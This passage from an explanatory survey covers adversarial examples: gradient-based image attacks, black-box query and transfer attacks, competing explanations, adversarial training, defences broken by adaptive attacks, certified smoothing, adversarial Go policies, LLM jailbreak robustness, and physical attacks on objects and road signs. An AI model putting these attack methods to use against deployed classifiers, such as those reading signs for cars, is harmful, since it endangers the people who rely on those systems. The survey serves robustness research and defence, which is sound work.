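Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

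| Model | Images | ε | Error on altered images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A budget of 0.25 lets each pixel change by a quarter of the range from black to white, which anyone can see. People can still read the digits because each pixel is essentially either ink or paper. On photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger network, with an ε of 0.007, which matches the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. The RBF network in the last row gives a high score only to inputs near a stored pattern, so its confidence fell sharply on the altered digits. Such networks don't generalise well enough to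 be useful replacements.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The fast method assumes that the slope at the original image holds across the whole budget. If the slope changes on the way, some pixels end up moving in the wrong direction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent, which checks the slope repeatedly:

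1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Reset any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value, and do the same for any that has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising, then start again from other random points and keep the best result.

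Resetting the pixels is the "projection" in the name. For example, with a budget of 8, a pixel with an original brightness of 100 out of 255 must stay between 92 and 108. If it starts at 105 and the step size is 2, two positive gradients move it to 107 and then to 109, which step 4 resets to 108. A negative gradient then moves it to 106. The fast method would have left it at 108 or 92, depending only on the gradient at the original image.

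This method isn't guaranteed to find the worst image within the budget, because a network's loss has many separate peaks and the method may climb a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much that matters by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The searches ended at clearly different images, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks. The results are consistent with this, but they can't rule out a rare peak that gradients don't lead to, so a network that resists this attack may not resist others.

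### Attacking without the parameters

All of these methods need the model's gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters. An attacker who doesn't have the parameters can often fool the target with an adversarial example made on a different model. An example's tendency to fool other models is called transferability. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar pictures or on the target's own answers, then attacks the substitute with projected gradient descent. If similar pictures are enough to train the substitute, the attacker may not need to query the target at all before the real attempt.

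Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by splitting 60,000 MNIST images into two halves and training networks on each half. They made examples that fooled one network every time, then tried them on the other networks.

| Network tried | Error on the examples as made | Error with the change enlarged | Error from random noise of the enlarged size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different design, same half of the data | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
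| Same design, other half of the data | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The smallest change that fools one network rarely fools another trained on different data. Increasing the average distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1 makes the change much more likely to fool both. An attacker who doesn't know the target's parameters can therefore use a larger change, at the risk that somebody notices it.

Attackers who have no useful substitute model but can query the target can still estimate the gradient if the target returns confidence scores. They raise and lower one colour value by the same small amount and compare the two losses. Repeating this for every value takes 301,056 queries, so twenty steps of projected gradient descent would take about six million. Changing whole blocks of pixels together reduces the number. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, there are 588 blocks over the three colours, so a coarse gradient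 takes 1,176 queries and twenty steps take 23,520. The coarse version is less effective for the same ε, because pixels within a block often need to change in opposite directions.

If the target returns only a label, the attacker can start with a picture that already gets the label they want. To have a photograph of a dog classified as a cat, they start with a photograph of a cat and blend in more and more of the dog. With ten queries, each halving the interval, they can find the point where the label changes to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. They then try small random changes at that point, see which ones keep the label "cat", and use them to estimate the direction of the boundary between the two labels. They step along the boundary towards the dog picture and repeat the process. Lowd and Meek's spammer did much the same with words. An attack that uses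 only labels takes more queries than one that uses scores.

Hiding the gradient is therefore a weak protection, because the changes that fool the model still exist. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that some defences distort a model's gradients so that the usual attacks fail, but that an attacker who knows this can recover usable gradients by querying the model.

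### Why do such small changes work?

Szegedy and colleagues first suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny, improbable pockets scattered among ordinary images. Test images would almost never fall into a pocket, but every test image would have one nearby. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the direction given by the fast method, however, the wrong answers formed long unbroken stretches rather than isolated pockets. Pockets also make transfer hard to explain, since there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to have them in the same places.

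Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. Designers build networks largely from linear pieces because these are easier to train, but in a linear function of many inputs, many small changes can add up to a large one. On this view, adversarial examples transfer because networks trained for the same task end up resembling the same linear classifier. In one test, when a maxout network and a plain linear model both got an example wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and an RBF network, which is much less linear, agreed on 54.3% of the examples they both got wrong.

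Later measurements count against the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks whose output consists of flat pieces joined at creases. If the explanation were literally right, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. They didn't, and the path between them crossed more creases than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption, which seems right for the strict version. The result doesn't rule out a looser version, because a count of creases doesn't show how sharply the slope changes at each one, and the fast method only needs most of the signs to stay correct along the path.

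Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why trained models give correct answers such a small lead over wrong ones. The shift ε × m × n grows with the number of inputs, but the ordinary score may grow too, so a larger shift may still not change the answer. A shift of 4.7 would reverse an answer with a score of 2.5 but not one with a score of 50.

#### Patterns that people don't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to features in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, and consider two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image.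 Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will also learn any useful features that are fragile, and an attacker can reverse them.

A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs by two independent measurements. Ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A faint texture averages +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The texture is fainter but more reliable, because its averages are four standard deviations from zero, compared with two for ear shape. If both measurements follow a bell curve, the most accurate classifier gives ear shape a weight of 4 and texture a weight of 800. A typical cat then scores 4 × 1 + 800 × 0.02 = 20. An attacker who can lower each measurement by 0.03 reduces the score by 24.12, which makes it negative, so the classifier labels the cat a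 dog. The attack would barely affect a classifier that used only ear shape, but that classifier would mislabel 2.3% of ordinary animals, compared with about four in a million for the one that uses both measurements.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looked wrong. They chose a new label for each training image, then made a small adversarial change to the image so that an ordinary network gave it that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled a cat, and the network would classify it as one. They then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

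The adversarial changes must have contained information about what real cats look like, rather than meaningless quirks of the first network, because the new network learned something useful from them. With randomly chosen labels, it got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the normal data. In a harder version, every image of one class had the same wrong label, so anything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% of the test images right.

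Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, using a network trained to resist attacks by adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples as training data. They built new images that kept only the features this network used. To make each one, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original training image. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way resisted attacks fairly well. When they used an ordinary network to build the images, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. Since only the data had changed, these results are a serious problem for the view that linear building blocks or the training method are enough to cause the weakness.

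The features account also predicts transfer, because two networks trained on similar photographs will pick up similar fragile features, whoever trained them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images made with one network, ResNet-50. Adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

The experiment shows that fragile features are one source of adversarial examples, but not that they are the only one. Ilyas and colleagues report that another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, had made adversarial examples that didn't transfer between models and from which a new network could learn nothing useful. They also report Gabriel Goh's finding that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label test came from visible features that had leaked into the changes. Leakage can't explain the 43.7% accuracy in the other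 test, because the visible features there would have led the network to wrong answers.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the claim that such features are useful in general. In the original experiment, features from one classifier trained on labelled images helped another classifier trained the same way. That result doesn't show whether the patterns are real properties of, say, cats or shortcuts that this kind of training tends to find. The distinction makes little difference to an attacker, since most deployed image classifiers learn from labelled images and the patterns would transfer between them either way.

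#### Accounts based on geometry

Other explanations focus on where the boundary between classes lies. Real photographs fill only a thin slice of the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary can tilt in directions in which photographs barely vary and still separate all the training images correctly, while passing very close to each of them. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains adversarial examples this way. The cat classifier has such a boundary, which tilts so far towards texture that a change of 0.03 is enough to cross it.

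Ilyas and colleagues analysed a mathematical version of that situation, with two classes that follow bell curves in many dimensions, and showed that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The accurate classifier in effect measures changes in standard deviations, so a change of 0.03 in texture is enormous, while the attacker's limit treats it as equal to a change of 0.03 in ear shape. This result fits both the geometric and features accounts, which can still differ over whether the directions in which the boundary leans carry real information. The relabelling experiment is evidence that many of them do, and Nakkiran's examples suggest that some don't.

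A more pessimistic geometric argument is that in a space with enough dimensions, almost every point may lie close to some error, however few errors there are. High dimension may limit robustness, but it can't account for how fragile ordinary networks are, because changing the training images helped even though the rebuilt images had as many pixels as the originals. Mądry and colleagues found that some successful changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. Contrary to simpler geometric explanations, then, adversarial examples do not all lie in a few directions that the gradient picks out.

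### Does anyone need an invisible change?

By 2018 dozens of papers had proposed defences against small changes to images, many of them citing security as a reason. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service that somebody would want to attack and where the attacker would have to keep the changed image indistinguishable from the original, but they found no compelling example.

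Examples from Gilmer and colleagues show how much freedom attackers usually have. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the video past a copyright detector, but the viewers want to watch it and will tolerate cropping or a large border. A spammer who sends an advertisement as an image can draw it from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. A person trying to get past a face-recognition camera needs to look unremarkable to the guards, who don't know the person's undisguised face. The most popular example in the literature is a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead.

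Gilmer and colleagues also object that a pixel budget is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, yet it changes many pixel values by far more than the usual ε. A defence could therefore meet its stated budget and still fail against changes that are just as hard to see. Resisting tiny changes may also lead a model to make more mistakes on ordinary images, and Gilmer and colleagues doubt that this trade-off would improve a stop-sign detector.

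Carlini and colleagues accept much of this, and Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers. Carlini and colleagues call the small-change threat model "highly limited" and agree that withstanding small changes doesn't make a model safe against realistic attackers. But they argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, since an attacker with more freedom can usually make the small change as well. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark that ranks defences, similarly treats robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

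A fixed budget also makes a claim about a defence testable. The claim that a model "resists realistic attackers" is hard to refute, but the claim that no altered image within 8/255 of the original fools it can be refuted with a single example. Carlini and colleagues add that searching for the worst case is useful even when attackers aren't the concern, because random tests can miss rare faults. A system that fails once in a billion cases has less than a 0.1% chance of failing any of a million random tests, whereas a search for the worst case might find the fault.

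The reply applies best to attackers who control the pixels directly, such as someone uploading a picture to a website. It is weaker for malware authors, who can't choose feature values freely, and for anyone whose image has to pass through a camera first. It also doesn't answer Gilmer and colleagues' main complaint. A defence that survives every change up to 8/255 has passed a minimum test, but it may still fail against other changes, such as the cropping that the people streaming the boxing match would use.

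## Defending against altered inputs: what failed and what holds

Researchers score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The busiest ranking on the RobustBench leaderboard uses the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs and a budget of ε = 8/255. A network with ordinary training classifies 94.78% of them correctly before the attack and 0% afterwards.

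### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest loss after an attacker has changed each training image as damagingly as the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets represents the attack, and the minimisation outside represents the training. If training could bring this worst-case loss close to zero, no change within the budget would fool the model on those images, however the attacker found it.

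Nobody can solve either half exactly for a large neural network, so the training loop approximates both:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Keep θ fixed and run projected gradient descent on the images, with seven steps of size 2/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ on the altered images.
4. Move θ a small step to lower that loss, throw the altered images away and take the next batch.

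The worst alteration to an image depends on θ, which has just changed, so each batch needs new altered images. Step 3 ignores this dependence and treats the altered images as ordinary data. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on altered images still fell steadily.

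Each update needs seven gradients for the attack and one for the parameters, so it takes roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary update. Later researchers mostly use ten attack steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for that version at nine times that of an ordinary update. The network also has to be larger. Some small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when Mądry and colleagues trained them on attacked images.

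Using the fast gradient sign method in step 2 would take much less computation, but it doesn't work at this budget. Networks trained that way learned to handle only the narrow set of changes that the fast method produces, and had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

With the full loop, Mądry and colleagues got these results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
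|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| Examples transferred from a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| Examples transferred from a network with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The same network reached 95.2% with ordinary training, so the defence lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs by 7.9 points. It almost completely stopped an attacker who used an ordinary network as a substitute, but accuracy fell as the attack was given more steps. A robust accuracy figure is only an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it. RobustBench now lists a robust accuracy of 44.04% for this defence.

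### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences looked better than adversarial training when they first appeared. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine that had been accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. All nine were said to resist white-box attackers, but none had a formal proof. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker, but the adversarial examples still existed and could be found.

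Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A pixel of 100 becomes 96, and so does a pixel of 101, so the measured slope is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But raising the pixel from 100 to 105, which is within a budget of 8, makes it round to 112, and the classifier's input moves by 16, twice the budget.

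Athalye and colleagues got past such defences by running the image through the real defence, then calculating the gradient as though the rounding step had not changed the image. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still produces an adversarial example.

Some defences transform each image at random, so a gradient measured once may not apply to the next transformation. The attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random transformations. Other defences clean up the image in a long internal loop, and a gradient calculated back through all the repetitions shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker can avoid that calculation by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

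These methods broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, under the threat model each defence's designers had chosen. Without added adversarial training, four of the seven ended with 0% accuracy and the other three with 5%, 9% and 55%. The 55% was on handwritten digits, an easier task. The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% at about half the budget.

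Athalye and colleagues also listed test results that should make a researcher suspicious of a defense, such as a single-step attack beating one with many steps, or an attacker without the model's parameters beating one who has them. Allowing larger changes to the input should make the attack succeed more often, and allowing unlimited changes should bring accuracy to zero, since the attacker could replace every photograph with the same grey square. If random guessing turns up adversarial examples when a gradient-based attack doesn't, the gradient is probably misleading.

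### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it tests. By 2020, researchers widely expected new defences to be tested against one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from three leading conferences, even though the defences' designers had already tried adaptive attacks. Some of their strategies worked on several defences, but no single strategy would have worked on all of them.

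An adaptive attack has to target the whole system, including any clean-up step, random choice or detector, and stay within the budget that the defence is claimed to withstand. It needs a loss that rises as the model gets closer to a wrong answer, and a way to recover the gradient if the defence hides it. The tester must keep adjusting the attack until it stops improving. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this process.

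People who run a public ranking can't give every entry that much attention, so RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. According to the project's description, an eligible defence must generally have non-zero gradients, make no random choices and contain no optimisation loop. These rules exclude most of the tricks that Athalye and colleagues had found. The project also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has reported.

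Four entries show the difference an adaptive attack can make. K-Winners-Take-All keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network. The other three build on a network that has already had adversarial training. One adds a block of differential equations, and the other two use *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which removes small variations in the network's internal signals, on the theory that they matter little for ordinary images but carry much of the attack.

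| Defence | AutoAttack | Best attack known | Original network without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |
| Differential equations | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse on a 2024 network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |

All three additions at first appeared to improve the original network but ended up scoring below it. They may not have made the networks worse, since a better attack might lower the originals' scores too. For K-Winners-Take-All, RobustBench also cites an adaptive evaluation on a different network that left only 0.16% accuracy.

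### From 44% to 74%

The defences that have held up on CIFAR-10 are nearly all forms of adversarial training. These RobustBench entries were among the most robust of their time:

| Year | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | What the researchers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | 87.14% | Adversarial training |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Extra unlabelled images |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Extra images and a much larger network |
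| 2023 | 70.69% | 93.25% | 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network still |

The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues still led in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first.

To find out how far more data and larger networks could take this approach, Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and fitted a formula to the loss:

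L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E does not change. A, B, α, β and E are fitted values, and B and E are higher when the synthetic images are less realistic.

The formula implied that the 2023 record holder was too large for its training data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the older network, which had 267 million parameters. The formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. That is up to a billion times the computation behind the 2024 record, so the estimate depends on the formula holding far beyond the scale of anything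 the researchers trained.

Flaws in the attack may explain part of the remaining gap. Three members of the research team correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 altered photographs that had fooled their best network. If people would also get all the others right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 photographs invalid because the alteration had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced a convincing picture of something else.

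The human figure is rough. It comes from three people who knew the project, and the pictures were designed to fool the network, not people, so it doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them. The invalid pictures account for only 28% of the network's errors. With those pictures removed, the network scored 79.49% and the people an estimated 96.46%, so the gap stayed at about 17 points.

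### The price in ordinary accuracy

In the toy example of cats and dogs, a classifier that ignored the fragile texture resisted attack but mislabelled more of the unaltered pictures. Real defences show the same trade-off, although papers about them often don't compare defended models with undefended ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 defended models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking with undefended ones. The defended models averaged 87.49% accuracy on unaltered images, 12.01 points below the best undefended model and 7.59 points below undefended models of the same or a similar design. For the ten most robust, the gap to the best undefended model was 5.85 points.

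Whether the defence is worth the lost accuracy on ordinary photographs depends on how often attacks occur. The best undefended model scores 99.5% on such photographs. If it scores 0% under attack, the defended 2024 record holder makes fewer errors overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the pictures. Compared with the undefended network on RobustBench, which scores 94.78% on ordinary photographs, the threshold is about 1.5%. The threshold is lower for an owner who loses more from a successful attack than from an ordinary mistake.

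Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can reduce the accuracy lost on ordinary photographs. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method that does this, is 95.19% accurate on ordinary photographs and 69.71% accurate under attack.

Robustness to small changes doesn't always carry over to other kinds of change either. In a RobustBench demonstration on 1,000 photographs with heavy artificial fog, an undefended network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. But adversarial training does help on average across all the types of corruption in that collection, which also includes noise and blur.

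### A guarantee from noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a limit that no attack can exceed. Their method works with any classifier f. It makes many copies of the image x, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, classifies the copies with f and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that f gives the winning answer A on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up B.

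An attacker now moves the image by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the noisy copies of the old and new images largely overlap, so the vote can't change much. The worst possible f determines the most it can change. Because the noise spreads equally in all directions, only a copy's position along the direction of δ matters. The worst f answers A on exactly those copies that become rarest after the move. These lie furthest in the direction opposite to δ and fill one side of a flat boundary.

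Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. For the region behind the boundary to have probability pA, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of the original image. The attacker's move brings the image closer to it by ‖δ‖₂, the length of δ. The probability of A therefore falls no lower than

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

By the same reasoning, the probability of B rises no higher than

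Φ( Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ )

A still wins if the lower bound for A is above the upper bound for B. Since Φ always increases, it is enough to compare the expressions inside the brackets, and rearranging them gives

‖δ‖₂ < σ/2 × ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues call the guarantee tight. A classifier with exactly this flat boundary would change its answer just beyond the radius, so pA and pB alone can't guarantee a larger one.

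The defender has to estimate pA from samples, which is why *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes the guarantee as probabilistic. If the model classifies all of 100 noisy copies as A, the defender can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.933. Taking pB as the remainder gives a radius of 0.75. With 1,000 unanimous copies the radius grows to 1.23, but each picture then takes 1,000 classifications.

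The radius also limits the total length of the change, whereas ε limits the change to each value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74. A radius of 1.16 covers moving them all by 5/255, but not by 8/255. The same change per value gives a greater length in a larger image. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy against changes shorter than 0.5. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, moving every value by a single brightness step gives a length of 1.52, three times the certified limit.

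The certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is right, so a picture of a dog that the smoothed classifier labels a cat can have a large certified radius. It also gives no useful protection against cropping or shifting a picture. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports work that uses other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, and negative results about what smoothing can achieve.

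Other methods can prove robustness for the ε = 8/255 budget directly, but they sacrifice much more accuracy on unaltered photographs. RobustBench lists one network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% that classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly.

### A superhuman player that loses to bad moves

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues doubted that making models better at their tasks would remove these weaknesses, pointing out that an attacker can often reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to the level of random guessing. Go is a good test of this because Go programs are far stronger than any human player.

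In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponent doesn't play Go well but wins by drawing KataGo into serious blunders. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

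KataGo's developers responded with a form of adversarial training. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and from December 2022 the developers started 0.08% of those games from positions typical of the attack, later raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. Wang and colleagues found that versions trained this way still had the weakness.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested later versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much adversarial training. A newly trained opponent won 91% of its games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, with KataGo examining 512 positions before each move. This opponent used a different trick, which led KataGo to give away two stones repeatedly. New opponents also beat a stronger network from May 2024.

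KataGo's developers trained it on positions from an attack that people had already found, whereas Mądry and colleagues' training method searches for new attacks on every batch. That search is possible for images because the budget defines which changes the attacker may make and the gradient indicates which ones to try. A Go opponent can play any legal move and develop a plan over a whole game. Because of these differences, and because so few of KataGo's training games started from those positions, the result is weak evidence against adversarial training in general. KataGo was already superhuman when the first attack beat it, which is strong evidence that skill alone doesn't remove the weakness.

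### Does thinking for longer help?

The new attack worked less well than the original when KataGo examined many more positions per move. Language models can also use more computation, by writing out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, against a variety of attacks. They added no adversarial training for these tasks and only let the models reason for longer. The attacks' success rate fell towards zero in many cases, with important exceptions.

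Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning also made smaller open models more robust. But when outsiders could read the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This could happen because each extra step is another chance to include something the attacker wants. If that chance is 1% per step, it rises to about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100.

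Extra computation also seems to work better alongside robust training than in place of it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helped most when the model was already fairly robust, and proposed that the benefit grows as the parts of an attacked input more closely resemble the training data. If so, longer reasoning will help least against unfamiliar attacks.

### Measuring progress gets harder

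Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that work on attacks against language models is making no progress. They describe even the small-change problem for images as largely unsolved after a decade. The rise from 0% to 73.71% on CIFAR-10 is real progress, but it depended on a small set of photographs, a fixed limit on the size of changes (ε) and an agreed way of counting errors. They argue that language models offer none of these advantages. Attackers can write any text, so there is no natural equivalent of ε, and words don't change smoothly, so the gradient is much less useful. Automatic attacks found worse cases than people did in image research, but people were still better at attacking language models when they wrote, which makes a thorough adaptive attack slow and expensive.

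Attacks are also harder to score. Testers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score without being safe. Companies also update their models without notice, so a researcher who fails to reproduce a published attack may be testing a different system.

Some of these difficulties are smaller for prediction manipulation than for jailbreaks. Testers must use judgement to decide whether a jailbroken chatbot's answer is harmful, but if an attacker wants a chatbot to give a particular false answer, testers can check the answer against the facts. They still have no complete list of the texts an attacker might try, so a low attack success rate applies only to the attacks tested.

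## Cars and robots: attacks placed in the physical world

The image attacks described so far assume that the attacker can set the value of every pixel. Someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign usually can't, because the pixels come from a camera in the car. They can paint the sign or stick something on it, but the camera then photographs the altered sign as the car approaches.

A change of a few brightness steps is usually lost when the camera is farther away. Suppose a sign is 200 pixels wide in a close photograph and 20 pixels wide from ten times as far away. Each pixel in the distant photograph averages an area that 100 pixels covered in the close one. If the attacker raised half of those 100 pixels by 8 steps and lowered the other half by 8, the average stays the same and the adversarial pattern disappears.

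Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) list further obstacles in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. The angle, light and weather vary, and dirt may cover part of the sign or the camera. Ordinary attacks spread their changes over the whole image, but someone altering a sign can't control the background, which shifts as the car moves. The changes to the sign must also be large enough for a camera to detect and use colours that a printer can reproduce.

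Researchers at first disagreed about whether these attacks could work in the physical world. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) credits Kurakin and colleagues with the first real-world demonstration, in 2016, and describes a 2017 paper that found such attacks hard to achieve under realistic changes of view. The two results are compatible because Kurakin's team photographed printed pages roughly head-on.

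### Optimising over many views

An attacker who doesn't know which picture the camera will take can look for a change that works across many possible pictures. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call this expectation over transformation:

maximise over x′ the average over t of [ ln P(target | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

x is the original surface of an object and x′ is the altered one. Each t turns a surface into a picture with a particular viewing distance, angle, lighting and camera noise. The distance d measures how different the altered and original objects look under the same t, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the attack. At each step, the algorithm samples a batch of views, calculates the gradient for each one and moves x′ in the average direction.

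A toy example shows why the average favours a change that works from every view. Suppose "stop sign" scores 2 points higher than the attacker's label in each of three views. Pattern A lowers this lead by 9 in the head-on view but has no effect in the other two. Pattern B lowers it by 3 in all three.

| Pattern | Lead head-on | Lead from the side | Lead from far away | Average loss for the attacker's label |
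|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7 | 2 | 2 | 1.42 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.31 |

The loss here is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's label. Both patterns lower the lead by 9 in total, but once the lead is well below zero in one view, lowering it further there barely reduces the loss. The search therefore selects B, which fools the classifier in all three views.

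For a solid object, t is a graphics program that draws the object in a particular pose. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to calculate. Athalye and colleagues tried this with ten virtual objects and twenty randomly chosen wrong labels for each. On average, the classifier gave the chosen label in 83.4% of random views, though the rate varied a lot between objects and labels.

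The researchers then added printing errors and camera noise to the simulated views, made two of the objects on a colour 3D printer, and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave another wrong answer in 31 and was right in 10. It had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

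An attack that works across a wider range of views is more visible. Athalye and colleagues found that it generally requires a larger change, and that solid objects need larger changes than flat images.

### Stickers on a stop sign

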